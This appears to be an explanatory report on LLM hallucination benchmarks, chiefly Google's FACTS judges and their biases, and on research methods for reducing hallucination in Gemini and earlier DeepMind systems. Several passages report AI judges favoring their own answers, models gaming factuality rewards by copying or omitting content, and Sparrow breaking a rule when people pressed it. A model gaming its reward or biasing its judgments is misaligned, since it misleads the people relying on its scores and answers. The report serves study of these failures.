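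*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly judges' errors can distort a comparison. Two judge models graded the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, gave to biology exam questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 behind with the other. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Applying a single correction to both models widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Corrections that used human labels for each model's own answers got the direction right in the best case, though they overstated Gemma's lead.

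Exam questions differ from document tasks, and these judges were unusually poor on Gemma, so this is more of a warning than an estimate for FACTS. Still, the correction can't safely turn FACTS leaderboard scores into true scores without separate error rates for each model, which neither version's paper publishes.

### Do judges favor their own answers?

Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23 points higher on average than other models' answers. This *self-preference* is their main reason for using several judges. But a judge may give its own answers higher scores because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises this objection and instead compares a judge's scores with independent estimates of quality.

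The version 1 results allow a fairer comparison, since all three judges scored each other's answers. GPT-4o gave the lowest scores, rating Gemini 1.5 Pro 12 points below the average of the other two judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 points below. It rated its own answers only 9 points below, a relative advantage of about 4 points. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored its own answers by nearly 5 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro by less than 1. The average of the three is 3.0, close to the published figure, so differences in answer quality don't seem to explain the models' preference for their own answers.

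Averaging three judges' scores cuts each judge's bias toward itself to a third, which still leaves GPT-4o's score a little over 1 point too high. Version 2 has only two judges, so half of any such bias remains. Anthropic no longer has a model among them, and xAI never did. If judges favor their own company's models, Claude and Grok are now at a slight disadvantage.

Other researchers have found such favoritism. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also tended to give higher scores to models from their own family. But older Claude models showed almost no bias toward themselves, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers more harshly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favored its own answers, ranking them 1.22 positions higher on average than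 the other judges did.

Averaging judges' scores doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judge models provided about as much information as only 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Adding a judge from OpenAI therefore protects FACTS better against favoritism than against subtle errors that both judges miss.

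### Memory, search and images

FACTS Parametric uses only one grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also supplied the draft answers that human annotators checked. It grades each response three times, and the grades are averaged. It can also grade a response "unknown" if the match with the reference is unclear.

To test this choice, Cheng and colleagues compared it with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking of the tested models stayed the same. This is reassuring about favoritism, although one of the panel's three models was Gemini. The comparison doesn't show how often the grades are wrong, because the panel was also made up of language models. Cheng and colleagues call the grader's accuracy high but give no figure. FACTS Search also relies on a single Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for grading, and they don't report comparing its grades with human ones.

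Still, judging is easier with a reference answer than when the judge must search a document for every claim. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions with official answers, found that its judge passed only about 3% of the incorrect answers but failed 15% of the correct ones, for example when an answer was right but not specific enough. Most FACTS Parametric answers are a name, a place or a number, which leaves even less room for disagreement. On that benchmark, a biased judge is a smaller worry than a wrong reference answer that Gemini drafted and the annotators missed.

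Answers about images are harder to grade. On FACTS Multimodal, the judge's estimates of how many essential facts an answer covered had a correlation of 0.64 with human estimates. Its macro-F1 was 72.3 for Coverage and 78.2 for No-Contradiction. Both scores are higher than those for version 2 of the grounding test, but an answer has to pass both checks, so an error on either one can reject a good answer. The judge passed only 64% of the answers that people considered sufficiently complete and 82% of those they considered free of contradictions. If these errors were independent, it would accept 53% of the answers that deserved to pass both checks. The best score on the test, 46.9%, may therefore depend as much on the judge's errors as on the model's ability.

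Cheng and colleagues don't name the Multimodal judge. If it is a Gemini model, favoritism is a particular concern. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a relatively strong preference for its own output when judging answers about images, while GPT-4o had little preference for its own.

### What independent tests found

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best outside check of the FACTS method. It tested the sentence-by-sentence FACTS prompt, lightly adapted, on four sets of summaries with human labels. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good summaries passed and the share of bad ones caught, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o averaged 76.6%. Its balanced accuracy on Google's version 1 validation set works out at a similar 75.3%, so Google's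 figures for that judge look believable. On FaithBench, a set of articles chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them, GPT-4o fell to 65.9%.

Several of these researchers work for Vectara, a company that sells tools for reducing hallucinations, and they propose their own method, FaithJudge, which shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. This raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0%. A majority vote of several judges reached 80.7%. FACTS could use the same approach, but people would first have to mark the errors in several answers for each of its 1,719 examples.

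Newer judges do much better on single claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims. Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 claims that one annotator marked as unsupported. These results probably overstate Gemini's accuracy, because the researchers used its verdicts to balance the samples between supported and unsupported claims. Checking one claim is also much easier than deciding whether a whole answer contains any error. Even so, the results suggest that automatic judges could have lower error rates than the current FACTS judges.

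*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were worse at checking claims that directly answered the question than at checking background details. If the question were whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a judge would be more likely to err on the claim about the fee than on a background detail. Scores also fell when the models had to find the evidence in longer texts or several sources, as FACTS judges must with a long document.

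A judge can even match the human average while disagreeing with people about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of an app that answers students' questions about policies, used GPT-5.4 to rate groundedness from 0 to 2. The model's ratings averaged 1.67, and people's averaged 1.63. But agreement on individual answers was only 0.40 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Averages can look accurate because errors in each direction cancel out, and they may not cancel for the next model.

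### How good are the human labels?

All these error rates treat the human labels as correct. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, checked that assumption on 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They used four language models to find answers that differed from the labels, had three judge models screen the reasoning behind those answers, and had people review the 344 cases that remained. The original label was wrong in 117 of these cases, and the language model was clearly wrong in 68. The other 159 were ambiguous.

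In total, 6.7% of the statements were mislabeled and 9.1% were ambiguous. After the researchers corrected or removed these statements, the macro-F1 of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck, a small specialized model, dropped from second place to fifth. The screening favored cases where the models' arguments were plausible, but people made the final decisions.

If the FACTS labels have similar problems, some of the answers that the judges supposedly passed by mistake were actually grounded. The true error rates would then be lower than the published ones, and the 78% ceiling would be higher. Long documents make such labeling mistakes likely, because a tired annotator can easily overlook the sentence that supports a claim. Experts can also label poorly. Huang and colleagues' specialists did poorly on their own, even though they could choose the reports they felt surest about and were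 told that hidden tests would affect their pay.

### Can Google rank its own models fairly?

Google competes on a leaderboard that it designed. The leaderboard's safeguards are the private half of each test, evaluation by Kaggle and, for grounding, a judge model from a competitor. Google collected the private questions, so keeping them private doesn't protect against Google. Kaggle isn't an independent evaluator either, because it is a Google company and is listed as an affiliation on both FACTS papers.

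The outside judges are the strongest safeguard, because readers can check their effect. Without Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts, Gemini 2.0 Flash still ranks first in the version 1 results with 81.4%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is still second with 80.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 76.8%, moves just ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 76.6%. Google's lead at the launch therefore didn't depend on its own judge. Readers can't do the same check for version 2, because its paper gives only the average of the two judges' scores for each model.

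Google has also published unfavorable results, such as Gemini 3 Pro's drop in grounding. For version 2, Google chose the two judges with the highest macro-F1, which left little room to pick a favorable pair. This evidence doesn't suggest that Google is rigging the leaderboard. The larger risk comes from choices that no safeguard covers, such as which questions to ask, how to weight the four tests and whether to penalize wrong answers.

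Publishing each judge's scores separately would take no extra work. An outside group could also label a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them, which would reveal both favoritism and unequal error rates. In an example from Lee and colleagues, where the judge passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones, about 200 labeled answers narrow the corrected score to a 10-point range. The FACTS judges make more errors than that, so correcting their scores as precisely would require more labels.

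## What has been tried to make the models more accurate?

Researchers at Google and elsewhere have tried four main ways to reduce the errors measured by these tests: having the model quote its evidence, having it use a search engine before or after it writes, rewarding it for accuracy during training, and having it decline to answer when it is unsure. Most of the main experiments date from 2022 to 2024. Today's models are far stronger, so the scores are out of date, but several of the failures have little to do with how strong the model is.

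### Answers that come with a quotation

GopherCite, which DeepMind built in 2022, answers a question and then quotes a web page in support. It sends the question unchanged to Google Search and writes up to 64 candidate answers, each based on one of the pages it finds. As GopherCite writes a quotation, the software allows only text that appears on the page, so it can't make up quotations. A *reward model*, a smaller language model that predicts which answers people prefer, then picks the best candidate.

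*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes training Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, to support its answers with quotes. The researchers gave Gopher a few examples of the format, and contractors selected about 5,000 good answers from its output for it to imitate. Contractors also compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used about 33,000 such pairs to train a reward model to score answers. In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, Gopher wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted Gopher's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

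In the main test, people judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The table shows how often answers passed both checks, on 115 short factual questions and on 121 requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

| Version | Short questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
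| With reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best version that picks from many candidates | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Human answers with evidence | 83.5% | no comparable figure |

Picking from many candidates helped more than reinforcement learning did. On the short questions, the imitation-only model with 64 candidates scored higher than the reinforcement-learning model with 64 (80.0% against 74.8%, with margins of error of 6 to 8 points). Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes the candidates too similar, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

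GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" when the best candidate's score falls below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, about 90% of its answers to the short questions were good, and about 80% of its explanations. But declining to answer also loses some good answers. Out of 100 short questions, GopherCite would give 80 good and 20 bad answers if it attempted them all, and about 63 good and 7 bad if it attempted 70. It would therefore avoid 13 bad answers but lose 17 good ones. The tradeoff is better for explanations, where it would avoid 19 bad answers and lose 11 good ones.

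### Why a supported answer can still mislead

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, people rated 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted text about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations are genuine, so checking only that they match their sources would not catch the errors.

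Having to quote a source makes such errors likely. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the model has nothing to quote for the true answer. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because someone had written an article debunking the 10% myth. Gopher, which didn't have to quote, gave truthful answers more often than GopherCite (31.0% against 22.4%), but it was also less informative, and a model can avoid saying something false more easily when it is allowed to be vague.

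GopherCite writes its claim before the quotation, so it may simply have found a passage that fits what it had already written. Menick and colleagues don't try to prevent this. They also point out that a single quotation can come from a study that others failed to replicate, or present one side of a dispute as settled. Some true claims, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher", have no quotation to support them, because one would have to list the occupations of every president.

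Better models don't remove these problems, since an accurate quotation from an unreliable page is still accurate. AIS has the same limit by design.

### Sparrow and the decision to search

A chatbot also needs a way to determine when a reply needs evidence. Sparrow, which DeepMind introduced later in 2022, writes four candidate replies without searching and four that each use one search result. Reward models select one of the eight, which also determines whether Sparrow shows evidence. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, found that Sparrow's choices matched human raters' judgements about whether to show evidence about 90% of the time. When it did show evidence for a factual answer, raters judged 78% of the replies plausible and supported.

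The researchers also fact-checked Sparrow's answers in 100 conversations and rated about 80% of them true or mostly true. The test was small, the researchers graded it themselves, and the questions weren't chosen to be difficult. They say it isn't hard to find cases where Sparrow is wrong.

In a direct comparison on GopherCite's explanation questions, 54% of Sparrow's answers and 59% of GopherCite's passed. GopherCite had scored 67% in its own paper, with the same numbers of candidates and questions. The 8-point gap between GopherCite's two scores is roughly what one would expect by chance from 121 questions, so differences of a few points between these early systems mean little.

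Sparrow gets only one fragment of about 500 characters at a time, so it can't combine sources. Searching can also make a chatbot worse. DeepMind had trained Sparrow to follow rules such as not giving medical advice, but when people tried to make it break this rule, it did no better than versions without this training. Glaese and colleagues suspect this was partly because it often found convincing web pages to back up such advice. They had also collected less training data for the rules where it did badly.

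### Putting search results into the prompt

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means finding relevant text and giving it to the model along with the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) lists web pages, private document collections and knowledge graphs among the possible sources. One of the simplest versions requires no training.

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, most of them at Google, wrote 600 questions for *FreshLLMs* (2023) and sorted them by how quickly the answers change. Some questions have false premises, such as one asking in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play. Their method, FreshPrompt, runs the question through Google Search and collects snippets, answer boxes and related questions. It labels each item with its source and date and places the items in the prompt from oldest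 to newest, so the latest information comes right before the question. The prompt also contains five worked examples of reasoning from such evidence.

They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4 in April 2023. An answer failed if it contained any false or outdated claim.

| Type of question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer never changes | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Answer changes over several years | 4.0% | 77.6% |
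| Answer changes within a year | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| False premise | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All | 28.6% | 75.6% |

The amount of evidence mattered most. Accuracy was 61.4% with one piece of evidence and 77.6% with fifteen. The order of the evidence mattered much less, and even shuffling it lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

Much of the gain came from questions that GPT-4 had refused to answer, so it doesn't show an equally large reduction in hallucination. Without search results, GPT-4 refused 60% of the fast-changing questions and got 12% right, so no more than about 28% of its replies were wrong answers. With FreshPrompt, 40.8% of its replies failed. Searching made correct answers five times as common, but if few of those failures were refusals, it also increased the number of wrong answers.

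Adding an instruction to check for false premises raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions with a false premise from 36.3% to 59.7%, but lowered its overall accuracy from 56.0% to 35.2%. GPT-4's overall accuracy hardly fell, so this may be a weakness of less capable models. FreshPrompt also runs only one search per question. Agents that search several times have since replaced this approach for harder tasks, including those in DeepSearchQA.

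### Writing first and checking afterwards

RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision), from Google Research, leaves the original model alone and edits its answer. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, give an example in which a text claims that the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. RARR handles it as follows:

1. A language model writes questions that cover everything in the text that needs checking, such as how often the nostrils switch.
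2. RARR sends each question to Google, splits the top five pages into passages of four sentences and keeps the most relevant passage. Here it finds an article that gives about two hours.
3. The model works out what the text and the passage each imply as an answer to the question, and decides whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, the model changes the text as little as possible, so "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours".
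5. RARR attaches up to five of the passages as evidence.

Searching with a question has an advantage over searching with the claim itself, because a query that contains the claim tends to find pages that repeat it. For example, one text stated that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article repeating it, while the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article that named South Carolina. SAFE might avoid some errors by searching with questions.

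Gao and colleagues measured the share of sentences that human raters judged fully supported by the evidence and the share of edited texts that kept their original intent. They compared RARR with EFEC, an earlier editing program.

| Kind of text | Before editing | After RARR | After EFEC | Intent kept by RARR | Intent kept by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4% | 43.4% | 48.3% | 90.0% | 16.0% |
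| Chains of reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 51.7% | 92.6% | 6.0% |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 95.6% | 39.7% |

EFEC gets its higher support rates largely by deleting text. Given a passage about an Indian pay commission with one wrong date, EFEC kept only the year the commission was created, while RARR corrected the date and kept the rest. But even after RARR's edits, most sentences lacked full support. RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. Some of these are too obvious to need a source, but others are hallucinations. The researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand and made them fully supported while keeping 88% of the text, so there is room to improve on RARR.

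RARR also makes new errors. In a text that correctly gave the American network NBC as the home of the series *In the Heat of the Night*, it changed NBC to MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, after finding a page inviting people to watch the series there. In another text, it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. A program that edits one claim at a time can easily miss other claims that depend on it.

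RARR dates from 2022 and used PaLM, an early Google model. Researchers still use it for comparison, as in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), which also revises finished text.

### When the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer

When a model is given documents and still answers wrongly, either the documents lacked the information or the model misused them. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate the two cases in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context *sufficient* if it allows a definite, plausible answer to the question. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be the one in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

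Unlike AIS, this test doesn't require an answer, so a system can apply it before responding. The context doesn't have to be true either, so the document that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars is sufficient for a question about where they took place. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 93% of contexts correctly in a difficult set of 115 examples.

The researchers then tested several models on three sets of questions. In MuSiQue, a set whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the contexts lacked enough information to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, but only 18.6% when it had them. The share Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

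A lower rate of declining to answer is partly desirable, since documents make more questions answerable. But when the context was insufficient, all the models still gave wrong answers in many cases where they should have declined. Gemini's 100% rate without documents also looks odd, since it must have been able to answer some of the questions. The instructions may have discouraged it from answering without documents, in which case its drop exaggerates the effect of retrieval.

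Better retrieval alone wouldn't fix this, because even with sufficient context, when models failed to answer correctly, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Refusing every question with insufficient context would lose many correct answers, because models got 35% to 62% of those questions right through memory, inference or luck.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals. Let *s* be the model's own estimate that its answer is right, and let *k* be 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. A logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, estimates the chance of a wrong answer:

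$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs + ck)}}$$

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from questions with known answers. The system declines to answer when the estimated chance exceeds a limit that its operator sets. The limit might be lower for a hospital than for a brainstorming tool.

This raised the share of correct answers among attempted questions by 2 to 10 percentage points for the Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, compared with using the model's confidence alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5 points on one set of questions when it answered about 70% of them. Gemma, a smaller Google model, gained nothing on MuSiQue. It got only 18.4% of those questions right, and its own low confidence already identified most of the errors.

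### Paying a model for accuracy

Developers can build the check into training instead of checking answers afterwards. Google Research tried this on summaries in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023). The reward came from an entailment model, which estimates whether a text *entails* a statement, meaning that someone who accepts the text should also accept the statement. This reward would discourage a summary from adding the year 2016 to an article that doesn't mention it, as in the BBC example, even though the year is correct. The usual training objective, which teaches the model to imitate human summaries, might encourage the addition.

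This approach needs no reference summaries, but a model can earn the reward without writing a good summary. A sentence copied from the article is fully entailed by it, and so is a short statement that leaves out everything difficult. Roit and colleagues warn that greater consistency can make summaries less informative or closer to copies. EFEC had this problem, although it learned from examples rather than from such a reward.

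Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training program tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for an answer *y*, and the second term measures how far the new model π has moved from the original π₀. A large β keeps the model close to its old way of writing and limits the gain in accuracy. A small β allows more accuracy but also more copying and omission. GopherCite's training used a similar penalty. Roit and colleagues report that people found their model's summaries more faithful, more relevant and more concise, so the trade-off isn't always bad. A news summary should be short anyway, which makes it a favorable case.

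For long answers, a developer can reward individual claims. How much the model then writes depends heavily on the exact rule. Imagine a model that could include 40 claims in an answer: 10 with a 95% chance of being true, 10 with 80%, 10 with 60% and 10 with 40%. If it knew these chances and maximized its expected reward, it would write as follows:

| Reward | Claims written | True, on average | False, on average |
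|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | at most 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 if true, −3 if false | 20 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| +1 if true, −1 if false | 30 | 23.5 | 6.5 |
| F1@40 | 40 | 27.5 | 12.5 |

If the reward is precision, a single claim from the safest group would score as well as all ten. F1@40 again rewards guessing. Which reward in the table is best depends on how much a false claim harms the reader.

*FactAlign* (2024) uses claim checks to give the model feedback on individual sentences and whole answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that when they used an automatic factuality score as the only reward, models learned to write less detailed or less relevant answers. Adding rewards for detail and relevance improved accuracy without shortening the answers. This is the most useful result for long answers because it shows that the reward causes the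 loss of information, which can be avoided.

Cost is another obstacle, since scoring 100,000 training answers at SAFE's original price of $0.19 per answer would cost $19,000. The checker's mistakes also matter more in training than in testing. The current FACTS Grounding judges pass about 42% of ungrounded answers, and a model trained on their verdicts would learn to make the errors the judges miss, which would raise its score without a matching benefit to users.

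### Why models guess

Even a perfect reward can't teach a model facts that its training text doesn't contain. Kalai and Vempala (2024) gave an earlier version of the argument about birthdays in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things are true. A calibrated model must reserve some probability for birthdays it hasn't seen. It has no information about which dates are right, so it spreads that probability over dates that are nearly all wrong.

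Later training can reduce errors by teaching a model to decline to answer or to mark its guesses, but adding missing facts at that stage can backfire. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this at Google Research with short factual questions. They sampled a model's answers to find out which facts it already knew, then trained it on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more errors on facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage.

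One explanation is that such training, along with teaching facts, teaches the model to give answers it has no basis for, which it may then do elsewhere. This is consistent with the view that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and later training mainly teaches the model how to use it. But the experiment used short questions in a narrow format, so it doesn't show how much harm new facts do when training a chatbot, which involves much more data and more varied tasks.

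Training a model on examples of declining to answer hasn't worked reliably either. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral, a small open model, on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. In many cases the trained versions got more questions right, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. Some versions declined more often but answered fewer questions correctly.

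### Setting a limit on errors

A system outside the model can also decide whether to show its answer. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, describe one way to do this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. The model answers the same question several times and then judges how many of the answers mean the same thing. If too few match, the system declines to answer, as it would with the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

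*Conformal* methods use questions with known answers to choose the threshold. With *n* such questions, the system picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers shown} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the error rate the operator will accept. For 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. If new questions come from the same source as the test questions, the expected error rate stays below 5%.

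This mathematical guarantee is real but narrower than it sounds. It limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. A system that answered only 100 of 1,000 questions and got 49 wrong would meet the 5% limit, even though nearly half the answers users saw were false. The guarantee also no longer holds when users ask different kinds of questions from those in the test, as they constantly do with a public chatbot. And if a model repeats the same misconception every time, its answers agree perfectly, so the system shows the error.

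A model's answers can also disagree when all of them are correct. Someone who asks for the name of a British city could get London, Leeds or Cardiff. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), also from Google DeepMind, distinguishes this harmless variety from a lack of knowledge by repeating a possible answer in the prompt. If a model has learned the capital of the United Kingdom, repeating "Paris" shouldn't move it far from "London". If it hasn't learned the answer to a question, the repeated suggestion easily changes its reply. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and many extra calls, which would add a lot of computation in everyday use.

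### Saying "probably"

Since 2025 researchers have paid more attention to responses that fall between a confident answer and a refusal. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers. They would set the penalty for wrong answers to match that threshold, using the same kind of scoring rule that Wei and colleagues suggest. This would reward models that can adjust to the stated threshold, answering freely in a quiz and cautiously in a medical conversation.

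Yona and colleagues, who count only confident errors as hallucinations, want models to express their actual uncertainty in words. This would help with GopherCite, which lost 17 good answers along with 13 bad ones by declining to answer. If it had shown all 30 with a warning that they were doubtful, users would have kept the good ones and known to check.

However, a warning is useful only if answers that carry it are wrong much more often than answers without it. A model that attached "I'm not certain" to everything would never hallucinate by this definition, but users would soon ignore the phrase. Useful warnings require the model to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, which Yona and colleagues identify as the ability that has improved least. Most current tests also make no allowance for hedged answers. FACTS Parametric, for example, ranks models by accuracy and gives no credit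 for a warning on a wrong answer.

### What Google says it uses

Google sells retrieval as a way to ground Gemini, and Google Cloud's *What is Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)?* advertises a search service that businesses can connect to their own data. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* describes a system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. If someone asks for the specifications of the server used in Project X, a single search might find only the server's ID. The newer system can use that ID to search a second database. This is a better use of sufficient context than simply declining to answer, because the system first looks for what is missing.

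Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes fine-tuning them to stay within supplied sources, answer accurately from memory, and hedge when a question can't be answered. The research on GopherCite, the entailment reward and abstention had the same aims, but that doesn't mean Google used the same methods for Gemini.

GopherCite's quotation format, RARR's editing, the entailment reward and conformal abstention are known only as research. Some experiments used Gemini models, such as the tests of sufficient context with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that doesn't mean Google built the methods into those models.

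## Have Gemini's hallucination rates fallen?

Gemini now gives fewer wrong answers to short questions, both from memory and with a search engine. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but when it didn't have the right answer, it still nearly always gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. The models that followed in 2026 do this much less often. Gemini hasn't clearly improved at working with documents, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's own test of grounding.

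### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro

The FACTS results that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025 offer the best comparison of these two models, because the same judges scored both models on the same questions. The error rate in this table is 100% minus accuracy, so declined questions count as errors.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro accuracy | Error rate before | Error rate after | Change in error rate |
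|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 63.9% | 83.8% | 36.1% | 16.2% | down 55% |
| Parametric | 63.2% | 76.4% | 36.8% | 23.6% | down 36% |
| Multimodal | 46.9% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 53.9% | up 2% |
| Grounding | 74.2% | 69.0% | 25.8% | 31.0% | up 20% |

Google DeepMind highlights the first two results in its announcement and puts the reductions at 55% and 35%. The 0.8-point difference between the Multimodal scores could be chance, because the scores have margins of error of 3.6 points. The other three differences are too large to be chance.

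The 55% reduction in errors probably overstates how much better Gemini became at searching. Cheng and colleagues used Gemini models to filter the search questions, which put Gemini 2.5 Pro at a disadvantage. Grok 4 and o3 both scored about 75% on the same set. If Gemini 2.5 Pro would also have scored 75% without that disadvantage, the reduction would be 35%. Gemini 3 Pro still beat GPT-5, the next best model, by 6 points, so filtering can't explain all of the improvement.

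Google's model page for Gemini 3 Pro reports a similar gain in factual recall on SimpleQA Verified, from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1%. That is 39% fewer failures, close to the 36% reduction on FACTS Parametric. Google made both tests, but their questions come from different sources, so the similar results are good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro recalls more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The same model page lists a FACTS Score of 70.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the paper lists 68.8. The paper's figure is safer to use because it is the average of four published scores and comes from the same table as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 62.1. By the paper's scores, the overall error rate fell by 18%, from 37.9% to 31.2%. That figure is of little use to someone who summarizes contracts with Gemini, because Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than 2.5 Pro on the one test that resembles that work.

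### The drop on documents

Allowing for the margins of error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's Grounding score is between 72.2% and 76.2% and Gemini 3 Pro's is between 66.9% and 71.1%, so the ranges don't overlap. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that each claim Gemini 3 Pro makes is more likely to be ungrounded, because one ungrounded claim fails a whole answer and longer answers contain more claims.

Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers contained 20 claims each, and errors were independent. A score of 74.2% would then mean that about 98.5% of its claims were grounded. If Gemini 3 Pro had the same success rate per claim but wrote 25 claims per answer, it would score 69%, almost exactly its actual score. Alternatively, Gemini 3 Pro may add more outside facts because it has learned more of them. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, but counting the claims in each model's answers would.

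The judges' mistakes also make the size of the drop uncertain. If the version 2 judges made the same share of errors on both models, the measured drop would be a little over a third of the real one, which would be about 14 points. If they wrongly flag more sentences in longer answers, the real drop could be much smaller than 5 points.

Other companies' newer models haven't reliably improved on Grounding either. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, up from 54.8% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

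Gemini's scores on version 1 of the test, which form a separate series, had risen from 80.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 83.6% for an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash and 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was probably tested on the same version. The judges' errors capped scores at about 89%, so version 1 could measure almost no further improvement.

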